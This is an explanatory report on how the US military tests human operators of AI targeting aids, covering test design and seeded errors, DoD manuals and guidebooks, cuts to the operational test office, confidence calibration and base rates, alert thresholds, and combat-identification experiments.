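| Group A | No aid | Current display | Display with image age |
| Group B | Current display | Display with image age | No aid |
| Group C | Display with image age | No aid | Current display |

Every operator works under all three conditions and never sees a scenario twice. Across the groups, each condition occurs once with each set and once in each session, so an unusually hard set or fatigue in the third session affects all conditions equally. But in this rotation, operators always use the display with image age straight after the current display, unless they start with it. A larger test would add groups that take the conditions in the reverse order.

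Such comparisons rarely happen unless someone plans them early. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the US Air Force's test practice, developmental tests examine whether a system complies with its contract. If the contract specifies only the model's accuracy, the contractor can meet it without any operator using the system. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

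### What the Pentagon's manual requires

Since December 2024, the US armed forces have had specific rules for operational tests of AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers these tests and live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Most of the manual concerns data and models, but it also lists what the services' test agencies must evaluate about people. The table below gives the main items, with one possible measure for each in the right-hand column. These measures are suggestions and don't come from the manual.

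| What testers must evaluate | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range | Show operators new scenes, ask what the system will mark, and compare their answers with its output |
| Whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome | Seeded errors, scored by whether and how quickly operators catch them |
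| Whether there is confidence between user and system, and whether the user can interpret its decisions | Trust ratings, compared with how often the user accepts right and wrong outputs |
| Usability, including the interface | Time and slips on routine actions, such as rejecting a label |
| The instructions and resources that users receive | Whether a newly trained operator can learn from them what the model cannot recognise |
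| How effective and suitable the human-machine teaming is | The pair's results against those of the person and the model alone |

The first two items are close to the ability an operator needs in the water tanker case. An operator who can predict that the model will mislabel tankers as launchers knows which labels to check, and one who recognises the error as it happens can stop the strike. The item on confidence is weaker because it does not require confidence to match the system's accuracy, so an operator who trusts a bad system completely would satisfy it.

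Testers must also assess accuracy, response time and workload. In this list, the manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a test agency could meet the requirement without measuring the operator's workload. Elsewhere, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The list doesn't set a pass mark or a minimum number of users, or require a comparison with unaided work.

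Seeded errors do not appear in it either, although it is hard to see how testers could evaluate reactions to unexpected behaviour without arranging some. The nearest requirement is that testers keep an independent dataset that developers never see and that allows for spurious or erroneous inputs. Testing with this data exposes weaknesses in the model, but it tests the operator only when the resulting wrong output is shown to someone who has to make a decision.

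The manual does not apply to generative AI, such as large language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The Department of Defense promised an update once test procedures for these methods mature. The manual still lists hallucinations, a typical fault of generative models, among the problems that test plans must take into account. General rules on operational testing presumably still cover the excluded systems, but testers have no procedures written for those systems. This is a large gap because the military has since added large language models to the Maven targeting platform.

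No revision of Manual 5000.101 had appeared by July 2026. The renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026, but it still dates this one 9 December 2024 and shows no later change.

### Behaviour, surveys and interviews

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a framework in 2024 for testing how AI systems work with their users. It sets out 13 concepts to consider when planning tests and argues for combining behavioural data with surveys and interviews.

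The concepts these tests measure fall into three groups according to the evidence they need. Reliance, response time and coordination show up in what people do, and the system's logs can record them. Trust, ease of use and feeling overloaded are partly experiences, so testers have to ask operators about them. Situation awareness (knowing what is happening around you and what is likely to happen next) and the ability to predict the machine are forms of knowledge, so testers have to compare operators' answers with the facts.

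A single method is rarely enough to explain why an operator made a mistake. Suppose a log shows that an operator accepted the false label "launcher" after four seconds. She may have trusted the system, run out of time, failed to find the "reject" button, or zoomed in and mistaken a hose for part of a launch rail. If she rates her workload at six out of seven in a survey, time pressure becomes a more likely explanation. If the testers then replay the episode and ask what she was looking at, she may mention the hose. Testers need to know the cause because each has a different remedy, such as more time, a clearer button, a sharper image or better training in recognising vehicles. An interview alone would also be poor evidence, because people forget and tend to give sensible reasons for things they did out of habit.

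A common survey asks operators how well they understood the situation. These self-ratings are particularly suspect because high ratings measure something closer to confidence than understanding. An operator who never noticed the bus beside the launcher does not know that anything was missing and has no reason to lower the rating. The captain's adviser on the *Vincennes*, who passed on the false report of a descent, would probably have rated his awareness highly.

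Freeze-and-ask probes test what operators know about the situation. The testers stop the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens and ask a few short questions, such as how many vehicles are on the road, which of them the system has marked, how old the image is, whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and where it will be in one minute. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record of that moment. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in the 1980s. Its questions cover what people have perceived, what they take it to mean and what they expect to happen. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley found that these objective scores differ from people's ratings of their own awareness.

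Probes depend partly on memory, so an operator who knows where to find the altitude but does not keep it in mind will get a low score. They also interrupt the work, and operators who are repeatedly asked about the age of images learn to look at the time stamp. Testers can reduce these problems by mixing relevant and irrelevant questions and by running some scenarios without a freeze. They should also avoid freezing the simulation just after a seeded error, because the pause gives the operator extra time to think about it. Some testers leave the screens on and measure how long people take to answer, which suits jobs where finding a fact quickly is as good as remembering it.

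### How many errors a test needs

Suppose operators catch all 30 seeded errors. Their true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. If they miss a share *m* of errors in the long run, their chance of catching 30 in a row is

(1 − *m*)³⁰

If *m* is 9.5%, the chance of a perfect score is 5%. By the usual convention, testers reject only values of *m* that would make a perfect score less likely than that, so they cannot rule out a miss rate of 9.5%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of errors, gives almost the same limit, 3/30 or 10%. One miss in 30 would raise the limit to about 15%. To show that operators miss fewer than 5% of errors, a test needs 59 catches without a miss, and to show that they miss fewer than 1%, it needs 299.

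These figures assume that observations are independent, which is seldom true when one person supplies several of them. Some operators check nearly every label and others hardly any, so an operator who sees two errors tends to catch both or miss both. The within-operator correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this tendency. When ρ is 0, knowing that an operator caught one error does not help predict whether they will catch the next. When ρ is 1, each operator catches either all errors or none, so testing twelve errors per person provides no more information than testing one.

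If *N* is the total number of observations and *k* the number of errors per operator, the equivalent number of independent observations is

*N* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Ten operators with 12 errors each make 120 observations. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, which leaves about 38. The next table spreads the same 120 observations over more people:

| Operators | Errors each | Equivalent independent observations | Miss rate still possible after a perfect score |
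|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 38 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 6 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 3 | 86 | 3.4% |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 2.5% |

Adding more errors per person soon yields little extra information. At this correlation, ten operators can never supply more than the equivalent of 50 independent observations, however long the test runs. The percentages are approximate. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test without any misses, so they have to use a value from earlier tests.

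A test that aims to predict performance on errors nobody has seen yet needs a variety of errors as well as a variety of people. If all ten operators see the same 12 errors, the test covers only those 12, and one tanker with an unusually visible hose can raise the overall result.

Comparing two displays takes even more people. If operators catch 60% of errors with one display and 75% with the other, testers need about 150 independent observations per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each operator sees 12 errors and the correlation is the same, that means 40 operators per display, or 80 in total, which few units could spare. The rotating design needs fewer because each operator's general tendency to check affects the results for both displays and largely cancels out.

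Small tests are still worth running during development, when the aim is to find faults rather than to estimate a rate. If a badly placed time stamp causes trouble for one operator in three, designers watching six operators have a 91% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The same six-person session at the end of development would not be enough to show that operators can tell right outputs from wrong ones, even if nobody had trouble.

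### How a test differs from service

Some critics of user tests point out that participants have to use the aid being tested, whereas in service they might switch it off, consult it only when unsure, or leave it running without looking at it. A test might then measure how well people judge advice they would never have read. Testers can address this by adding sessions in which the aid is optional, and recording when operators open it and where they look. Compulsory sessions are still needed to measure judgement, because if people consult an optional aid only on hard cases, their aided decisions will come out worse than their unaided ones even when the aid is useful. The optional sessions measure habit, but people who know that testers are watching may look at the screen more than they would in service, and only service logs can show whether they do.

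The high frequency of errors in a test is a more serious difficulty. Seeding errors may raise the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 20%, and people who have just caught one mistake look harder for the next. They will then be more vigilant in the test than in service. The review by Lyell and Coiera supports this worry, as it linked constant accuracy in an automated system to more automation-bias errors.

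The extra errors also distort the pair's overall accuracy, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Take an operator who accepts 95% of right outputs and catches 60% of wrong ones:

| | Machine alone | Operator and machine |
|---|---|---|
| In the test, with 20% of outputs wrong | 80% | 88% |
| In service, with 2% of outputs wrong | 98% | 94.3% |

The break-even condition for equally bad errors implies that the same person appears to help in the test but does harm in service. Testers should therefore report *c* and *r* separately and combine them using the error rate they expect in the field.

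That correction assumes that *c* and *r* stay the same, which they may not. An operator who finds that the machine is nearly always right will probably reject fewer right outputs and catch fewer wrong ones. One remedy is to analyse each operator's first seeded error separately, before it has made them more alert. Forty operators then provide 40 independent observations, and a long run of right outputs beforehand makes the first error more like one in service. Another is to run a few long sessions at a realistic error rate and see how far *r* falls. Airports insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real baggage while screeners are at work. A targeting unit could do something similar with recorded or simulated feeds, but planting a false target in a live operation would need a barrier between that target and the weapon that could not fail.

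The model may also change after the test. A new version may stop mistaking tankers for launchers and start mistaking cranes for them, so operators who had learned to check tankers will check the wrong objects. The manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain the model, and it requires the program manager to set criteria that trigger new testing after the system enters service. Testers can keep a reserve of seeded-error scenarios that crews have not seen and run a fresh sample of operators through them after an update. This costs far less than a new operational test, but somebody must still decide, as part of certification, which updates are big enough to need one. The test is worth running despite these objections. A poor result is fairly safe to believe, because an operator who misses planted errors while alert and under observation is unlikely to do better on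 a quiet night shift, but a good result needs support from the longer sessions and the logs.

### The 2025 guidebooks

Pentagon manuals set out what the services must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. In 2025 the department issued two developmental testing guidebooks relevant to AI.

The first, from February, is the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, which explains why a good test result may not carry over to new conditions. Model outputs are hard to predict, depend on the training data in complex ways, and can change after a small change in the input. Developers also alter the systems quickly. The guidebook discusses the CDAO's test frameworks and summarises how a test strategy should address several concepts in human-systems integration. Like the manual, it does not properly cover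 generative AI, which the department left for a later release along with a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning.

The second is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). It covers systems that act physically in the world, such as uncrewed vehicles, and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it does not cover a program that draws yellow boxes or ranks targets for an officer. The department admits that its models and measures for human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also says that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers.

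None of the three documents covers a language model that drafts target proposals for a person to approve. The manual excludes generative models, the February guidebook postpones the subject, and the September guidebook leaves out systems that only advise. A test team could still use seeded errors and freeze probes, because neither method depends on how the software produced its output. But a false sentence in a fluent summary can be harder to define and score than a false label, and a team that wanted to skip such tests could say that no AI-specific rule required them.

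### Cuts at the operational test office

The military services run their own operational tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office in the Pentagon, oversees these tests and wrote Manual 5000.101. On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

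Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, using figures from a Government Accountability Office audit. Hegseth ordered the testing office's authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The testing office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024, after several years in which the number stayed between 237 and 266. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs left the list when they finished testing or when the department cancelled or merged them.

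The remaining staff told GAO, according to its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), that they had more programs than they could handle, some in unfamiliar fields, and that they saw a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty system had gone undetected. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up the fielding of weapons but weaken independent oversight.

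The main danger for tests of operators is that nobody outside a program will insist on them. Testing with typical users, a control condition without the aid and enough seeded errors takes time, and a program under pressure to deliver has reasons to skip them. Under the manual, the test office approves exceptions and deviations only for programs on its oversight list, and many newer projects are not on it. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route that bypasses some of the usual steps. The office's staff told the auditors that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law.

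Outsiders can also see less than before. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a campaign group that has republished the reports and considers the removal illegal. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that by the end of August readers needed a Defense Department access card. An official justified the restriction by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. A list of the errors operators fail to catch would indeed help an enemy, but it would also let researchers outside the Pentagon check whether an interface had improved.

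The CDAO is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions in February 2026. The CDAO is now part of the department's research and engineering branch, and its officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. An analysis of staffing and workload at the test office was still under way in June 2026.

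## What a confidence score means for a target

Suppose the box around the vehicle under the trees is labelled "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.90. This score means a 90% chance that the vehicle is an enemy launcher only if several conditions hold, and on most roads at least one of them fails. An operator might well read it as a 90% chance regardless.

### Where the number comes from

The vision model is a classifier. It first computes a raw number for each category on its list, for instance 4.0 for launcher, 1.6 for truck and 0.1 for car. A common last step, called softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, which gives 54.6, 5.0 and 1.1. It then divides each result by their sum, which gives scores of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

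Softmax scores always add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. If a vehicle unlike anything in the training data produced −1.0, −3.4 and −4.9, the match with every category would be much weaker, but the score for "launcher" would still be 0.90. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as relative. It shows which known category fits best, but not whether any of them fits well. Some detectors score each category separately, so their scores need not add up to 1, but those scores also reflect only what the training examples contained.

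The label "launcher" doesn't mean the vehicle is hostile either. It could belong to an ally, or be a burnt-out wreck or an inflatable decoy. A model that learned only to tell vehicle types apart has no information about who owns them.

### Checking the score against the record

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Among all the outputs that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.80, about 80% are correct. Nobody can check this on a single vehicle, so testers collect many outputs with known answers, sort them into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share that was right. An invented test of 1,000 outputs might look like this:

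| Score | Outputs | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 200 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 400 | 96% | 85% | 11 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the outputs. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 11 = 9 points. The formula ignores the direction of the gaps, so testers also need to report that this model is overconfident in every bin. The result depends somewhat on how they draw the bins, and it is unreliable in small tests. With only 25 outputs in a bin, a model whose true accuracy is 90% could easily score 80%.

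Scores can also be easy to calibrate without being useful. A model that gave every output in this test a score of 0.74 would be almost perfectly calibrated, because about 74% of them were right, but identical scores wouldn't help anyone decide which labels to check. Operators need scores that are also lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

Developers can often repair overconfidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax, using examples with known answers to choose the constant. Dividing by 2 in the example above would lower the launcher score from 0.90 to 0.69 and leave the label unchanged. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) used temperature scaling to cut one image model's calibration error from 9.4 to 1.6 points on images like those it was trained on.

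### The same box on two roads

Even when a system's error rates are known and stable, the chance that an alert is correct depends on what share of the vehicles in an area are hostile. Suppose a system flags 95% of hostile vehicles and 5% of harmless ones. If 1,000 vehicles pass and 20 are hostile, it flags 19 of the hostile vehicles and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 28% of its 68 alerts are correct.

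That percentage is the positive predictive value, the share of target alerts that are real targets. The share of real targets among all the objects the system looks at is the base rate. Bayes' rule connects them. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

positive predictive value = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With the figures above, this is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 28%. Only the base rate changes in the next table:

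| Hostile vehicles per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The last row might describe a column of vehicles leaving an enemy base, and the second row a country road in the same district. The operator sees the same yellow box in both places. If she learns from the column that the boxes are nearly always right and keeps accepting them on the road, she will be wrong most of the time there.

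The operator's checking only partly makes up for the false alarms. If she accepts 95% of correct alerts and rejects 60% of wrong ones, she approves alerts on about 18 hostile vehicles and 20 harmless ones on the road. With the column, she approves alerts on 451 hostile vehicles and 10 harmless ones. Better detection would hardly help on the road, since catching all 20 hostile vehicles would only raise the share of correct alerts to 29%. To raise that share to 90%, the developers would have to cut false alarms from one in 20 harmless vehicles to about one in 460.

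The base rate affects confidence scores in the same way. Say developers calibrated the model on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers, so that a score of 0.90 meant odds of 9 to 1. The odds before looking at the picture were even, so the picture multiplied them by 9. On a road where one vehicle in 50 is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 49, or a 16% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. This correction assumes that launchers look the same on the road as they did in the test set, and that other vehicles do too, which is doubtful.

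A display could therefore show the expected share of right alerts for the current area next to the box, though experiments are needed to find out whether operators use such a figure well. The figure depends on a base rate, which someone has to supply from a rough intelligence estimate. In the table, the share of right alerts rises from 16% to 50% as the number of hostile vehicles rises from 10 to 50 per 1,000. A range would reflect this uncertainty better than a single percentage.

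### What breaks calibration in service

Error rates also change from place to place, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) attribute worse performance in aerial vehicle detectors to differences in surroundings, road networks, vehicle types, resolution, light and camera angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, lists conditions a system must cope with, including new target types, different sensors, partly hidden vehicles and electronic jamming.

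A targeting program's confidence can stay high when its accuracy drops, which makes the drop more dangerous. Major General Daniel Simpson described an example from a US Air Force test in 2021. Developers had given an experimental program images from a sensor used to look for a single missile at a slanting angle, then switched to a sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was then right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

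A much larger study found the same pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, adding simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean pictures the models were right 84% of the time on average, and most were well calibrated. They were right 34% of the time at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered nearly the whole picture. The low accuracy is unsurprising, since no analyst could do much with a picture like that, but the models' confidence scores stayed too high, with calibration errors between 32 and 82 points at the worst level.

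Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling, the standard repair, on clean pictures, as a developer would have to before deployment. It failed under the third level of cloud, leaving the average error of the models trained on satellite and aerial imagery at 40 points. Another method, which replaced the model's final layer, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. The models' scores also became useless for choosing which cases to send for human review. On clean pictures, setting aside the 10% of outputs with the lowest scores made the rest more accurate. That gain shrank to nothing as the damage to the pictures increased, because many of the wrong outputs had high scores. Sending only low-scoring targets to a second analyst would therefore protect a unit least in bad weather, when it most needs the extra check.

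Hekler and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in ordinary photographs. Three recent models were underconfident on familiar pictures, and their calibration improved when the pictures changed, while older models' calibration got worse. The two studies are compatible because in both, unfamiliar pictures tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which can improve an underconfident model's calibration before making it overconfident. Recalibrating one of the recent models removed its initial underconfidence, and on severely damaged pictures its confidence scores were worse than without the adjustment. The newer models' advantage also did not carry over to medical images, so a developer cannot assume that it holds for drone video.

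Both studies relied heavily on simulated damage, whereas *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used real changes of place, equipment and base rate across eight tasks, several of them medical. Starting from a large pretrained model helped, as did averaging several models. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the examples used for recalibration. But methods that made scores more reliable in unfamiliar conditions often made them less reliable in familiar ones. A developer whose contract specifies performance on a standard test set will tend to favour reliability in familiar conditions.

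Software can also detect unfamiliar conditions directly, by comparing the model's internal activity on new pictures with its activity on the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) considers this for drones, where the check has to run quickly on a small onboard computer. A warning that the scene is unlike the training data would give the operator information that the score cannot provide.

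An opponent makes confidence scores less reliable because he controls the conditions in which the system has to work. Camouflage mostly causes the system to miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in a 2026 article on the Air Force Times site that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all still camouflaged. Decoys cause false alarms, and a good decoy has the features that produce a high score. A calibration curve from a test range doesn't show how camouflage or decoys affect the scores unless the testers included them.

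### The school bus

In an example from the CDAO's 2024 test framework, a classifier always returns its best guess from the categories it has, but the operator believes it can also return "unknown". When the camera passes over a school bus, the classifier labels the bus a personnel carrier.

If the system could answer "unknown", as the operator believes, she would be right to treat the label as evidence that the vehicle resembles a personnel carrier. Since it cannot, the label may mean only that a bus looks more like a personnel carrier than like a tank. The model is working as designed, and a calibration test without buses would have found nothing wrong. Asking the operator in a knowledge test what the system does with a vehicle outside its list would expose her misunderstanding, but would not help her with the next bus if she had no time to look closely.

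The other remedy is to give the system an "unknown" output. The simplest way is to reject low-scoring outputs, on the assumption that unfamiliar objects score low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that deliberately misleading images can break this assumption by scoring high. Ordinary images can also break it. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and then showed them 50 others. Among the unfamiliar aircraft that scored 0.9 or more, 48% passed as a known type under a score threshold with an older image model, compared with 87% with a stronger model that was much better at naming the known types.

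The paper's own method checks whether an object lies close to the training examples of its assigned category. It cut the 87% to 7%, but the share of known aircraft rejected rose from 48% to 70%. The trade-off was much better on photographs of everyday objects, where 34% of the high-scoring unfamiliar objects passed instead of 76%, and the share of known objects rejected stayed at about a quarter. A bus should be easier to tell from a personnel carrier than one aircraft variant from another. Still, an operator who sees "unknown" for most real targets will soon ignore that label.

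Radar researchers call objects outside the target list "confusers". In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), two of them from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained models to recognise ten kinds of target and reject everything else. They used simulated radar images plus 250 real ones. When every test image showed one of the ten targets, a combination of 25 models identified the target correctly 92% of the time. When the test included confusers and the system could reject an image as unknown, overall accuracy fell to 74%, largely because the system mistook many confusers for two of the target types. The 92% figure therefore doesn't tell a buyer how well the system rejects objects outside the target list, such as school buses.

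The display also has to make clear whether "unknown" means that the model scored launcher and truck about equally or that the vehicle matches nothing on the model's list. A sharper image may resolve the first case, but in the second the operator has to identify the vehicle without the model's help. "Unknown" is not a reason to treat the vehicle as suspicious or as harmless in either case.

### Who sets the threshold

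The alert threshold decides which of these scores reach the operator at all. Take the road with 20 hostile vehicles in 1,000 again, with invented but plausible error rates:

| Threshold | Hostile vehicles flagged | Hostile vehicles missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| 0.70 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.90 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 92% |

Which of these rows to choose depends on how bad each error is, and this differs between an alert and a strike. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed launcher, then considering only those two errors, a strike is justified only when the chance of a launcher exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. An alert only asks the operator to check. If missing a launcher is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the system should raise an alert whenever the chance exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Alerts and strikes therefore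 need different thresholds. A unit that set its alerts at the strike level would hide most doubtful launchers from the people who could identify them.

These percentages are real chances, not raw scores. For the model calibrated on a half-and-half test set, a 91% chance on this road corresponds to a score of about 0.998. A commander who orders a threshold of 0.91, believing it means 91% certainty, would be accepting targets with chances much lower than 91%.

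The threshold may come from a formula. Flynn and colleagues chose the value that maximised the share of confusers caught minus the share of real targets wrongly rejected. This is reasonable in a laboratory comparison, but it gives both errors the same weight and does not account for how many buses there are for each launcher. A commander who answers for the consequences should choose the threshold, advised by someone who can explain the error rates on local data.

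Operators should see the current confidence threshold and any change to it. If a commander lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 between shifts, the next operator sees two and a half times as many boxes and may conclude that many more enemy vehicles have arrived. If operators could adjust the threshold themselves, they could look for weaker detections when they have time. But a tired operator might raise it to shorten the queue, so the system should log each change and show the number of detections just below the threshold.

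### When a language model states its confidence

A language model can also give a percentage if asked, but it does so by generating more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, rather than how often they are right when they do. The model also computes a probability for each word it produces, but that number concerns the wording. It divides probability between "launcher" and "missile vehicle" even though they may describe the same object.

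Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest part of one test, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34% when the true chance of being right was under 10%. Models that work through a problem in steps before answering did much better on that test than ordinary chat models, whose confidence figures were nearly always round numbers. A display that shows "85%" from an ordinary chat model therefore suggests more precision than the figure has.

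Small models, the kind that might fit on a field computer, can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside models that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated, and used it to correct the stated figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) improved calibration through training, on 16 sets of academic questions. Developers can therefore improve stated confidence, and testers can check it with the same bins they use for a classifier score. They would need to test on military material, because good calibration on academic questions is little evidence of good calibration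 on battlefield reports.

The language model inside Maven ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to the Air Force Times article. If a model of this kind turns a classifier's score of 0.71 into the phrase "assessed with high confidence as a launcher", the reader cannot tell whether the confidence came from the classifier, an analyst's report or the way the language model usually phrases things. The interface should show the original score, its source and the threshold next to the sentence, so that the operator can see that it rests on only a single detection barely above the threshold.

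## Telling operators how reliable the system is

An accurate reliability figure is useful only if operators decide better when they have it. The closest tests come from combat identification, the task of deciding whether a person or vehicle is a friend, an enemy or neither. Between about 2001 and 2011, American and Canadian researchers gave people imperfect aids for this task, and in some studies also told them how reliable the aids were. Several of these aids imitated laser or radio devices rather than AI, but operators faced much the same problem of deciding how far to trust a short output that is sometimes wrong.

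### "Friend" and "unknown"

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes a US Army device for individual soldiers. The soldier points a rifle-mounted laser at a figure. If the figure's helmet has a working transponder, the transponder sends back a coded signal and the soldier gets the reply "friend". If no valid signal arrives, the reply is "unknown".

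A "friend" result is strong evidence that the target is friendly, because hardly anyone else can produce the code. An "unknown" result is much weaker evidence, because enemies, civilians and friends without a working transponder all produce it. The chance that an "unknown" is an enemy depends on how many friends lack a working transponder and on who else is in the area. Where friends and civilians greatly outnumber enemies, they may account for most "unknown" results.

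A single reliability figure for such a device is easily misunderstood. Kogler tested an aid that he called 60% reliable. In each run it recognised three of five friends, and it returned "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies. It therefore gave the intended reply for 13 of 15 targets, or 87%. A "friend" reply was always right, and an "unknown" reply meant an enemy 10 of 12 times, or 83%. A soldier told only "60%" would not know that this figure is not the accuracy of either reply.

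### From slides to live ammunition

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) ran the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. Ninety-one college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at a US Army base and decided whether camouflaged soldiers were present. The experiment compared unaided work with aids that were right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Whatever the aid's accuracy, misuse (over-reliance) was more common than disuse (under-reliance), with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13 respectively.

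Even so, rejecting right advice may be a bigger problem with a good aid than following wrong advice. Suppose the two figures mean that students followed 27% of wrong advice and rejected 13% of right advice, and that these rates held for both aids. In 1,000 decisions with the 90% aid, students would have followed 27 wrong outputs and rejected 117 right ones. With the 60% aid, they would have followed 108 wrong outputs and rejected 78 right ones. When people treat both aids alike, their most frequent error is rejecting right advice from the better one. A truthful reliability figure could therefore help with both aids, by making people accept more advice from the better aid and less from the other.

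Kogler took the question to a firing range. Twelve US military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. The camouflage pattern showed which were friends, and each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless the soldier hit it. Goggles let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. The soldiers worked without an aid, with the 60% aid and with one that recognised every friend, and they heard its replies through a headset. Each soldier went through all nine combinations, with five friends and ten enemies in each. Adding up the individual results gives the number of friends shot, out of 60 in each cell:

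| Light through the goggles | No aid | 60% aid | 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

Even the poor aid cut the total from 83 to 38. Using an aid did not visibly slow the soldiers. Although querying a target took 1.9 seconds, the average time to the first shot at an enemy was 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without. The soldiers failed to engage about one enemy in ten in every condition.

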